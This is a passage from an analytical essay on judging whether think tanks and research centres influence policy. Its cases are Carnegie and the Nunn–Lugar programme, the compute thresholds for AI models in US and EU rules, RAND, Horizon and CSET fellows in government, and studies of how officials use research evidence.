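Carter's briefing was only one of the differences between the amendment that failed and the one that passed. Several of Soskis's sources treat the failed amendment almost as a control group, because Congress rejected it before the briefing and passed another version afterwards. But the new version was also narrower and concentrated on weapons, whereas the old one had included humanitarian aid, retraining and housing for Soviet officers. The new version had a respected Republican sponsor, and Soviet visitors had been in Washington asking for help. There is also no earlier vote to compare with the 86–8. Soskis writes that several senators had voted against the first amendment and changed their votes, but according to Nunn, opponents spoke against it on the floor and it never came to a vote.

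The claim that Carter's study gave Nunn the idea fails a hoop test, because Nunn had already proposed helping the Soviets to control their weapons. His concern went back to the mid-1970s, when a guard at an American nuclear base in Germany slipped him a note and later told him about drug use and low morale among the troops. Carter and Perry themselves recall that it "turned out" at the meeting that the senators and their aides were working on a similar scheme. This admission is strong evidence because Carter had good reason to present the idea as his own.

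Even so, Carnegie may have influenced Nunn earlier. Nunn was at a conference in Budapest when he heard about the coup, and Andrei Kokoshin, a Soviet expert who had also attended, persuaded him to come to Moscow. In an interview with Budjeryn (2017), *Sen. Sam Nunn*, he said he thought Carnegie had sponsored the conference. He and Lugar had earlier described it as an Aspen Institute event. Both could be true, since Carnegie helped pay for Aspen's seminars for members of Congress. If years of such meetings shaped Nunn's views, the explanations "Nunn's own idea" and "Carnegie's influence" partly overlap. Finding out would require records of what the speakers proposed at those meetings and what Nunn believed beforehand.

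There is better evidence that the study helped to persuade other senators. Nunn and Lugar wrote soon afterwards that, once their colleagues knew Carter's analysis, hostility to aid for the Soviet Union seemed minor compared with the danger. They said they had never seen opinion in the Senate change so abruptly. Their account would be even more convincing if it came from a senator who changed sides, because Nunn and Lugar had an interest in presenting their victory as the result of reasoned argument. Carter and Perry add that some senators at the breakfast had other motives for agreeing, and that Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining.

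The strongest rival explanation is that Soviet visitors persuaded the senators. NTI (2012), a non-profit that works on nuclear security, recounts that senators heard from the visiting Russians as well as from experts. Lugar later emphasised the warnings from Russian leaders, and one of Kutchesfahani's interviewees insisted that nothing would have happened without them. Kutchesfahani also credits the visitors with persuading the senators to present the money as a matter of national security instead of charity. Soskis doubts this, because American researchers had been making that argument too. An assessor could look for senators who heard only the Russians or only the experts, and compare how they spoke or voted.

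Carter probably influenced the text, since he stayed after the 19 November meeting to draft the bill with three Senate aides. It is harder to tell what he contributed, because many of the law's provisions were already in the failed amendment. Identifying his contribution would require looking for provisions that appear in the study and the law but not in the amendment, which Soskis had not done. A former assistant on the Harvard project told Kutchesfahani that Carter had not come to promote any particular programme, but that without the study Congress might have lacked the content for its response.

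This case also tests how far to trust insiders. On Think Tanks' *Say it with confidence* (2025) proposes that when a varied group of well-informed people are sure that an organisation was instrumental, evaluators should accept this as evidence of impact. It quotes a colleague who thinks a single credible source may sometimes be enough. Nunn was as well informed as a source could be, yet his accounts differed in emphasis. In 1995 he told his audience that Carter's report had had "an astounding effect". In 2017 he recalled working out what became the bill with his staff on the plane home from Moscow, and didn't mention the Harvard study.

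Both accounts may be accurate, since one explains how the second attempt succeeded and the other how the first proposal began. But an assessor who had heard only one would have reached the wrong conclusion. Nunn also had an obvious reason to be generous in the 1995 speech, which he gave at a White House forum and began by thanking Jane Wales, who had worked on nuclear security at Carnegie before she joined the White House. In 2017 his interviewer was from Harvard's Belfer Center, the successor to Carter's old centre, which makes it more striking that he credited his own staff.

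Carnegie's share of the credit is a separate question from Carter's. Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, arranged the meeting of 19 November, and one of Kutchesfahani's interviewees called him its "principal instigator". Soskis could not establish whether Harvard would have produced the study without foundation money. The MacArthur and W. Alton Jones foundations had supported related research, so Carnegie would have to share any credit with them. Soskis quotes a casebook on American foundations that says attributing the law directly to the grants would be "a gross oversimplification".

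Carnegie could safely claim that it paid for the study, brought its author to the two senators at the right moment, and so helped them to revive a failed proposal within two weeks. Even a Cato Institute critic of the programme described Harvard's Carter as involved in creating it. Carnegie's claim to have helped expand the programme is easier to check. In March 1992 it helped to pay for Nunn, Lugar, Carter, Perry and others to visit Russia and Ukraine. The senators then got defence conversion, environmental clean-up and officers' housing added to the programme, all of which had been in the amendment that Congress rejected in 1991.

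### The compute threshold: from research to rules

The historical record for compute thresholds is much thinner. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The total is a convenient trigger for regulation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The EU AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and gives its developer additional duties. Outside estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's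 best model at the time, were around 2 × 10^25. By those estimates, the European threshold covered GPT-4, while the American one was above all existing models. A centre that takes credit for "compute thresholds" should therefore specify which one it means.

Researchers had been interested in measuring computing power for several years. In 2018 OpenAI published an analysis of how fast the computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing. The 2020 report on trustworthy AI, which OpenAI led and FHI staff helped to write, recommended that laboratories measure in detail the computing power a project uses. In July 2023 GovAI led a paper on regulating the most advanced models, which discussed training compute as one way of deciding which models to cover. Some of its co-authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind so, as with the malicious-use report, it is hard to separate the centre's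 influence from the companies'.

GovAI states that it "produced some of the earliest work" on compute governance. It doesn't claim to have caused either threshold, but a reader might infer that it did. The two papers it links to came out in February and March 2024, after the American order and after the EU negotiators had agreed. As published papers, they fail the hoop test for both thresholds. Officials might have seen drafts or talked to the authors beforehand, but GovAI would need to produce the drafts or the meeting dates to show this. The July 2023 paper is the better candidate because it came out in time.

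Companies had also proposed the idea to politicians. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that the government could set a threshold of computing power above which special rules would apply, although he preferred one based on a model's capabilities. About a week later, OpenAI again suggested a threshold for capability or computing power in a post.

Officials also had relevant experience of their own. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China, using the chips' computing performance to decide which ones to cover. In July 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with seven AI companies, and several of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. A threshold just above GPT-4 would be a natural way to express that condition as a number.

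### RAND and the executive order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a major part in preparing the order. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the findings in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico found that a senior information scientist at RAND and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contained the reporting rule. A RAND spokesperson replied that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

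Cruz also writes that Matheny "openly admitted", days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped to draft it. Other journalists have quoted a weaker remark. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a key executive action expected the following week. Analysis can inform an order without supplying any of its text. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which does not rule out a role for his staff.

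Each of these people had a reason to slant the account. A chief executive addressing his own staff wants them to feel that their work matters. A spokesperson for an organisation that depends on its reputation for neutrality wants to make its role sound routine. Cruz opposed the order and wanted to show that outsiders had written it. In his letter, he accused RAND of helping the government to censor Americans and pointed out that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk. It is still fairly certain that RAND's work contributed to the order, because all three accounts agree that it did and RAND conceded in its reply that it made recommendations for specific provisions.

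This doesn't show that RAND proposed the compute threshold. Section 4 covered many other subjects, including safety standards, cybersecurity and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and RAND has experts on most of them. RAND's drafts could have been about any of these, and someone else could have written the reporting rule.

Cruz also notes that the order contains all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. This match adds little, because Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND was already helping to draft the order, the testimony may match it because Alstott knew what the drafts contained. To use the match as evidence, an assessor would need to find the same recommendations in RAND documents from before the White House started drafting.

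Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor starts with a 30% chance that RAND proposed the threshold, and considers Politico's findings three times as likely if RAND proposed it as if it did not. Those findings raise the probability to 56%. The testimony would be almost equally likely to match the order whether or not RAND proposed the threshold, so it should hardly change the figure.

### Separating the rival explanations

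| Explanation for the threshold | Best evidence so far | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| RAND proposed it | Politico's account of written drafts for section 4 | A RAND draft that contains the figure and is older than any government draft |
| Officials thought of it | The 2022 chip controls and the 2023 voluntary commitments | An internal memo that contains the figure and is older than RAND's involvement |
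| Companies proposed it | Altman's testimony in May 2023 | A company's submission that contains the figure, with an official's note on it |
| ChatGPT made action urgent | Biden signed the order eleven months after ChatGPT's release | Records showing that officials took the first workable trigger they could find |

Some of these explanations account for different parts of the policy. The alarm after ChatGPT's release explains well why the White House issued an order in 2023, but not why the order's trigger was based on computing power. Altman's testimony may help to explain why officials found such a trigger acceptable, since a leading company had already suggested one. Neither explains the choice of 10^26. An assessor should therefore ask separately why there was an order, why it required reports, why it used computing power as the trigger and who picked the number. A centre could have been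 decisive in the choice of number without influencing the rest.

The biological threshold may be the most useful clue. Many people had discussed thresholds for computing power by late 2023, but far fewer would have thought of a separate one, a thousand times lower, for models trained on biological data. If that idea appears in one organisation's earlier papers and nowhere else, it would be nearly conclusive evidence that the organisation influenced the reporting rule.

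The rival explanation, that the policy came from officials' own ideas, is also less distinct from the influence of research centres than it seems. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worked in the White House until June 2022 and hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy there. An idea could have reached the order through a former employee of a centre, without any centre submitting a proposal.

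The documents that would settle the matter are hard to get. American law closes a president's records to public requests for five years after the president leaves office, so nobody can get the White House drafts this way before January 2030. The government can withhold confidential advice for longer. RAND could publish its own drafts at any time. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had advised the government on the order, so any answer it sent him would be worth requesting. In the meantime, an assessor can ask the officials who drafted section 4 which other figures they considered.

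None of the evidence about RAND bears on the European threshold. The EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 a few weeks after Biden signed his order, so they may have borrowed the American method and chosen a stricter number, or they may have relied on European advisers. A centre that claims credit for the European threshold would first have to find the earliest EU draft that contains the figure.

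## Assessing influence through people who enter government

Some of the officials who write AI policy used to work for the centres that study it, or entered government on fellowships funded by the centres' donors. These officials may have more influence than papers do, because a former researcher inside a ministry can answer whatever question comes up that day, draft the text, explain it to the minister and suggest which outside experts to consult. A paper covers only the question its author had in mind, and someone in government still has to read it.

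Suppose a researcher leaves the imaginary centre that wants governments to license dangerous virus research and joins the health ministry. When the ministry's lawyers object to the licensing clause, she rewrites it. The ministry publishes the clause under its own name, and she has no reason to cite a report she knows by heart, so a count of policy citations would miss her work. The centre's citations might even fall after she arrives, because her colleagues can ask her instead of reading its reports.

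The centre can't simply count her work as its own influence, because she takes instructions from the minister and may have believed in licensing before the centre hired her.

### Routes into government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, runs the best-known fellowship in this field. It gives specialists in AI and biotechnology about ten weeks of part-time training, helps them find a host in government or at a think tank, and pays them while they work there. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls meeting technical experts whom CSET considered risky hires because they had no policy experience.

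Open Philanthropy started the programme under its own name and spent about $2.9 million on the 15 fellows of 2022. Its grant record lists ten at think tanks and only five in government: one with Senator Martin Heinrich, one with a Senate subcommittee and three in federal agencies. The post *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* puts the second group at 20 fellows. By January 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing 35 more, its largest group yet, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce.

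A second route is secondment. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a federal agency can borrow someone from a university, a state government or certain non-profits for up to two years, and negotiates with the person's employer over who pays. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, examined four agencies that seemed likely to use the scheme often. People on secondment made up less than 1% of each agency's civilian staff in every year from 2016 to 2020 (*Personnel Mobility Program*, 2022). They may lead projects and assign work to civil servants, but may not appraise, reward or discipline them.

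The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal staffing, has no complete count of secondments across the government. It refused GAO's request to collect one, partly because of the extra work for agencies. It also pointed out that agencies generally keep accurate records of their own, according to Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022). An assessor therefore has to ask each agency separately.

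Governments also hire centres' former staff as ordinary officials or political appointees. Nobody keeps a central list of these moves, so the assessor has to compile one from old staff pages and career profiles.

Finally, a centre can train people. GovAI ran a three-month fellowship in Washington to speed up participants' careers in AI policy, with 13 people in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026. It also teaches a part-time course for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Three groups had finished the course by November 2026, and a fourth was due to finish in December. The course may be the easiest of these routes to evaluate, because the participants are already in their jobs. GovAI could ask them before the course, and again a year later, how they would handle the same policy problem.

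### What alumni counts leave out

Horizon's main evidence of success is that its fellows stay in the field. In its call for applicants, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon reports that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, gives an earlier figure of 100%. Horizon's job advert describes the fellowship's core goal as maximising the number of people who move into technology policy. By that standard it is doing well, but these figures don't show whether alumni gave good advice or whether anyone listened to them.

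"Policy" also includes think tanks, where two-thirds of the first fellows worked. A fellow who spends a year at the Brookings Institution and then takes a job at another think tank counts as a success without ever working for the government. An assessor should ask for separate figures for Congress, the executive branch and think tanks.

A high figure is also weaker evidence of influence if the fellows would have gone into policy anyway. Horizon chooses people who want public-service careers and are willing to accept government pay. If 90% of its alumni stay in policy and 60% of the finalists it narrowly rejected do too, the fellowship may account for the policy careers of about 30 in every 100 fellows. Horizon could make this comparison because it knows who its finalists were.

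Several organisations can also count the same person. One of Horizon's 2022 fellows worked at CSET, which could list her among its own alumni. RAND has hosted Horizon fellows too, so adding up the alumni of all three organisations would exaggerate how many people they have brought into policy.

Where fellows work matters more than how many there are. Fifteen fellows are a tiny share of congressional staff, and another fellowship for technologists placed the same number in Congress in 2026 alone, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. But *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), citing a Politico investigation, reports that in October 2023 the three senators who led AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a closely related subject. Those three fellows could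 have had more influence than a much larger group in other offices.

### CSET and the chip export controls

CSET is a useful test case because its funding is well documented and two of its leaders worked in the White House shortly before the government adopted a major policy on AI chips. According to the Washington Examiner, Open Philanthropy gave the Georgetown University centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity.

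That policy, the October 2022 export controls on China, covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The news site Semafor has called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's attempt to restrict chip exports. This description could refer to more than one rule, because the government tightened the controls a year later. An assessor would need to find out which provisions he worked on.

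Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom-of-information law and reported in April 2026 show that Matheny hired Buchanan on secondment from Georgetown to help develop AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore funded his pay, although critics of these arrangements often say that donors pay the salaries of government staff.

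The newspaper reports nothing from the documents about who first proposed the chip controls or what Buchanan advised, and it reports no instructions to him from CSET or Open Philanthropy. It acknowledges that the men's ties to CSET do not mean the centre or its donors dictated their views, and that donors often support people who already agree with them. That concession deserves some weight because the rest of the article is about a possible conflict of interest.

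The alleged conflict concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who, with his wife Cari Tuna, provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. He was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and in 2025 Anthropic sent the Trump administration a letter urging it to keep the chip controls. The letter shows that Anthropic supported the policy, but the company wrote it more than two years after the first rule, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic or its investors had any part in making the policy.

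The dates also make it harder to credit CSET. The first Trump administration had already restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei, and in December 2020 it put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on its trade blacklist. Both happened before Matheny or Buchanan joined the White House, so the general idea of denying China chip technology did not come from them. They could have influenced the decision to restrict whole classes of chips instead of individual companies, or the choice of which chips to cover. Matheny left four months before the rule came out, so Buchanan is more likely to have influenced the final details.

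### Three explanations for the same career

Even if Buchanan did shape the controls, CSET's share of the credit would depend on what it had done for him. It might have changed his views, hired him because he already held them, or taught him things that helped the White House carry out a policy it already wanted. The same possibilities apply to any fellow or former employee.

| Explanation | What an assessor would expect to find | What the centre could claim |
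|---|---|---|
| The centre changed the person's views | Their writing takes a different line after they join, and colleagues remember the change | Some influence on which policy the government chose |
| The centre selected someone who already agreed | They argued for the policy before they joined | Influence only if it helped them into a job they would not otherwise have got |
| The centre supplied skills | Officials wanted the policy before the person arrived, and the person's drafts changed technical details | A better or faster policy, but not the decision to have one |

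More than one explanation can be true of the same person. A centre may choose someone who is already worried about AI, persuade them that chips are the best place to intervene, and teach them enough about chips to draft a rule.

For Horizon, the first explanation looks the weakest. Ten weeks of part-time training, much of it on writing memos and how Washington works, is unlikely to convert many people, and Zwetsloot denies that Horizon teaches policy positions. There is better evidence of selection, at least at the start. In its call for the original fellowship, Open Philanthropy sought people with an interest, experience or expertise relevant to the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society. People who apply to such a programme are probably more worried about long-term risks than the average engineer, though they may not agree on how to regulate these technologies. Horizon now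 says that it does not screen applicants for ideology, but the pool could still be one-sided if only certain kinds of people hear about the fellowship and apply.

The skills explanation also has some support. Fellows choose which hosts to approach, hosts choose whom to accept, and the host then directs the work. One of the first fellows helped to run a federal programme that gave out free COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. Horizon also reports that nearly all its fellows find a host, but this is weaker evidence of demand than it seems, because Horizon pays the fellows and many offices would accept a qualified assistant for free.

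The case of the fellow who worked for the Republican senator Jim Banks shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. In August 2025, Banks introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. While the fellow worked in his office, Banks's staff also drafted letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The fellow may have suggested the bill, or Banks may have already wanted a tougher policy on chips and picked a fellow who could help. Researchers could start by checking whether Banks's speeches and letters from before the fellow arrived called for such a policy.

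A fellowship could collect better evidence at little cost by asking all its finalists for their views on a few policy questions when they apply, and again two years later. If the fellows' views changed no more than those of the rejected finalists, the programme probably did not persuade them. If the two groups agreed from the start but differed from other technologists, that would suggest that people with particular views apply. Only large differences would be informative, because the groups are small. In a class of 35, ten percentage points is three or four people. An assessor could also check what fellows did for hosts who disagreed. If fellows drafted strict rules for one senator and attacked strict rules for another, they were supplying skills rather than promoting a particular policy.

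### The conflict-of-interest charge

A Politico report in October 2023 started the public argument over the fellows. As Lazzaro summarises, Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen people in key congressional offices, federal agencies and influential think tanks. One of them had come to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI, which had also received money from Open Philanthropy. Politico described the fellows as part of a network "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks". Critics feared this would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would restrain technology companies.

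Senator Ted Cruz made a different complaint in a July 2024 letter to the commerce secretary (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda". He thought that Biden's executive order on AI would stifle new companies and protect established ones. He noted that agencies had completed every action due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. He suspected that people on secondment had done the rest of the work, though the letter also raises other explanations, such as agencies giving existing staff extra duties. In December 2024 he asked the attorney general to investigate whether GovAI and other foreign organisations should have registered as foreign agents (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024).

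Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects to the arrangement regardless of the policy that results. He told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was inserting staff into Congress who might write the laws that govern it, which he called "a conflict of interest."

Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors have a wide range of political views, and that hosts decide what the fellows work on. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently of Open Philanthropy from the beginning, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies. In his experience, some people who have worked at large AI companies become quite critical of them. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective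 altruism or export controls. Fellows have also published essays against the most apocalyptic arguments about AI.

When Open Philanthropy advertised the original fellowship, it said that it believed American policy would shape how AI and biotechnology developed, that it considered their long-term effects a priority, and that it wanted to help people with similar interests try policy work. Buchanan replied to the Washington Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that President Trump had also used secondment to hire AI experts.

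These replies address the charge that donors give orders, for which the critics offer no direct evidence. They are less convincing on whether donors have too much influence over who enters government. A donor who likes the kind of person a fellowship attracts does not need to ask for a particular policy. Horizon's claim that its donors have varied views is also hard to check. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of that. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors whom the filings do not have to name.

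An assessor could test the claim that fellows crowd out other concerns. The critics disagree about what the fellows displace, since Politico's sources feared too few rules for technology companies and Cruz feared too many. For each office that took a fellow, the assessor could list its bills, hearings and letters on AI for the two years before and after, and do the same for similar offices without one. If work on discrimination or privacy fell only in the offices with fellows, the critics would have a strong case. One of Zwetsloot's examples is evidence against the claim, because that fellow worked on checking AI tools for fairness, but Zwetsloot chose the examples himself.

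Cruz also asked the Commerce Department to name everyone on secondment or a similar scheme and provide their job title, office, AI work and written agreement. These are the right records for assessing influence, and an assessor could request them from any agency. The agreements should show who paid.

### Who gains from large claims

Critics and centres disagree about whether the influence is legitimate, but both gain from describing it as large. A journalist who finds a network that "took over Washington", as Politico's headline put it, has a better story than one who finds a dozen junior staff among thousands. A senator can use the network to discredit an order he opposes. Horizon has to recruit staff and raise money, and its job advert describes the post as a "high-leverage" chance to influence who will lead AI policy. An assessor should therefore not treat the two sides' agreement that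 the fellows are influential as independent confirmation.

Funders have a similar incentive, because a grantee's success reflects well on them. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, hired Caleb Watney to lead its public policy work. Watney had co-founded IFP, a think tank that the funder had supported from early on. Its announcement, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), praises IFP's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact". The praise may be deserved, but Coefficient Giving was also justifying its past support for IFP and its decision to hire Watney.

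A centre's incentives to claim influence can also change. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". A centre with links to the movement now has reason to play down its influence in public while still emphasising it to donors. An assessor should therefore ask to see the centre's grant applications and check whether they describe a fellow's work in the same way as its press statements.

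## Estimating what would have happened anyway

Even good evidence that a centre contributed to a decision, through a report, a draft or a former employee, doesn't show what would have happened without the centre. Nobody can observe that, and it is unusually hard to estimate for policy on catastrophic risk. There is no control group, and a centre may work on only five or six policies in a decade, too few to reveal a pattern. Each policy has many causes, including accidents, elections and the work of other organisations. The decision may also come ten years after the research, when the officials who read it have moved on.

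### The dispute over attribution

Some evaluators conclude that nobody should try to estimate what would have happened anyway. On Think Tanks long took this view, calling attribution "a mirage" because policy emerges from negotiation among many people. It advised think tanks to track smaller changes, such as what their direct contacts did differently. In 2025 it partly revised this view after interviewing dozens of people about the Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research, which supports health research in poorer countries. Many interviewees named particular policies that the Alliance had strengthened and believed these changes would not have happened without its support.

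Politics is complex, which is a good reason to distrust precise estimates but not to avoid rough ones. Historians and courts often judge whether one event would have happened without another. The interviewees' confidence is a weaker reason to revise an estimate, because an official knows what she read and when, but has no special knowledge of which other organisation would have filled the gap or what her successor would have done.

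In an older post, On Think Tanks criticises the usual compromise of claiming only a contribution. It argues that contribution "is the same as partial attribution", and that think tanks and their funders rarely consider the alternatives. The policymaker might have acted anyway and used the study afterwards to justify the decision, other organisations might have been making the same proposal, or the change might have come later.

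This is mostly right, because a contribution in Mayne's sense already implies something about what would have happened without the centre. But a contribution has no stated size, and the law might have passed anyway. A centre that claims a contribution should also explain which of the three alternatives it has ruled out, and how.

The same post goes further and argues that think tanks are probably not responsible for their influence at all, because their money, staff and access come from others and a politician who copies a proposal is entirely responsible for that choice. This confuses responsibility with causation. A minister is answerable for a clause copied from a centre, but the clause might not exist if the centre had never written it. By the same argument, the minister would probably not be responsible either, since a minister's power comes from voters and a party.

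On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* (2024) proposes judging think tanks by how useful they are. It lists policies that went ahead despite think tanks' objections. For example, all of Britain's international development think tanks opposed merging the aid department into the Foreign Office. In Peru, schools stayed closed for two years during the pandemic, although former directors of two leading think tanks served as education minister for most of that time. These cases show that access doesn't guarantee influence, but they can't show how often think tanks succeed, because they were chosen as failures. The successes a university chooses to report have the same limitation.

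Usefulness is easier to monitor. Guy Lodge, then at the British think tank IPPR, took notice if funders turned down too many ideas, if the government went more than a week or two without asking for a briefing, or if the progressive press ignored IPPR's work. These are sensible warnings that a think tank is losing its audience. They are not enough for an existential-risk centre, because the uses that On Think Tanks lists include lending politicians credibility and taking the blame for ideas that fail, and a centre could do both for years without reducing any risk. Measuring usefulness also requires a counterfactual, since an official who valued one centre's briefing might have got an equally good one from RAND.

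An assessor should therefore attempt the estimate and give a wide range. In another post, On Think Tanks attributes the difficulty to a lack of data, not of methods, and calls for samples large enough to show which strategies tend to work. A few studies of officials and of policy change have samples close to that size.

### Experiments on how officials use research

The best experiment took place at a 2016 convention for newly elected Brazilian mayors. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research about tax collection. Of those invited, 37.9% attended. The presenter explained that reminder letters to taxpayers had increased payments in several trials. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns to ask whether they sent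 such letters.

Mayors who choose to attend a session on tax research may already be keener on collecting tax. The researchers therefore compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who stayed away. Of the uninvited towns, 31.7% used the letters. The gap between the two groups was roughly 4 percentage points, which implies that attending the session raised use of the letters by an estimated 10.3 points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about zero to 21 points.

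Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy and uncontroversial. They also concede that the mayors may have responded to learning about the letters rather than to the evidence, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

Evidence seems to matter less once officials have to act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities tested new wording or designs for letters and emails, for instance to get people to pay their bills. The cities had helped to design the trials and had already cleared any political obstacles, but they adopted the new version after only 27% of the trials. The rate was 30% when the trial found a statistically significant improvement and 25% when the new version did worse than the old one.

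The best predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent a similar letter. Cities adopted the change in 14 of 21 cases (67%) where they did, and in 6 of 52 cases (12%) where the letter was new. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia, since cities already have staff and a routine for sending an existing letter. This comparison is not an experiment, because the cities chose what to adopt, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for many other differences. A centre that wants governments to license virus research might therefore do better to propose an extra condition for existing laboratory permits than a new licensing agency.

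In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American local officials pairs of imaginary programmes with randomly varied features. A large measured effect, compared with none, made officials 28 points more likely to recommend a programme. A favourable political context, compared with an unfavourable one, added 8.9 points. Evidence from a randomised trial instead of a focus group added 2.2 points, which could be chance. Only 0.7% of the officials emailed took part, and their recommendations had no real consequences. The result is still a problem for existential-risk centres, which cannot offer the kind of evidence that moved officials most because nobody can measure how many extinctions a policy has prevented.

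Carey Doberstein's experiments show how much more officials can trust research when it is credited to a university instead of a think tank. He randomly switched the authors' names on research excerpts that civil servants in British Columbia rated. He explains in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* that crediting a text by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, to the University of Toronto raised the odds of a higher rating by nearly 300%, to almost four times their original level. If 30% of readers had found the text credible under its real name, that increase would raise the figure to about 63%. When he credited a Toronto paper to a left-leaning think tank, the odds fell by 68%. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016) reports the same pattern among 701 analysts in four Canadian provinces.

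This affects the counterfactual for university centres. If Cambridge repeated a proposal that an independent think tank had already published, it would add no new idea, but officials may take the proposal seriously only when they see the university's name. However, Doberstein measured credibility ratings for texts on the minimum wage and income tax, and did not test whether a more credible text changed anyone's decision.

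The finding that carries over best from these studies is that a short, direct briefing can sometimes change what a government does. The importance of existing routines probably carries over too, but the size of the effects does not. Licensing virus research would need a law and would burden scientists, who would object. A national government also makes that decision once, whereas the Brazilian experiment could average over hundreds of towns. None of these studies lasted long enough to detect the slow spread of ideas that Weiss described.

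### How often policy changes

A base rate, meaning how often similar policies change, gives the assessor a starting point. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, 2008) describes a study of a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. According to Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, the lobbyists had a 40% success rate in changing policy over four years.

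Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues explain in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* that the richest lobbying groups were often not the most likely to succeed, because rich and poor groups usually fought on the same side.

Suppose a centre backs ten proposals and governments adopt six within four years. If each proposal had a 40% chance of adoption without the centre's support, and the outcomes were independent, governments would adopt six or more about 17% of the time even if the centre had no influence.

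The 40% figure is only a rough guide, since it depends on the period and on which proposals count. The researchers found that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two, as quoted by the Progressive Policy Institute. Every issue in the sample had already attracted lobbyists, so a proposal that only one centre has ever made probably has a much lower chance of being adopted. Grossmann (2010) writes in *Policy Change Networks, 1945-2008* that nearly all efforts to change American federal policy fail, which may be true if "efforts" includes every idea that somebody tried to promote.

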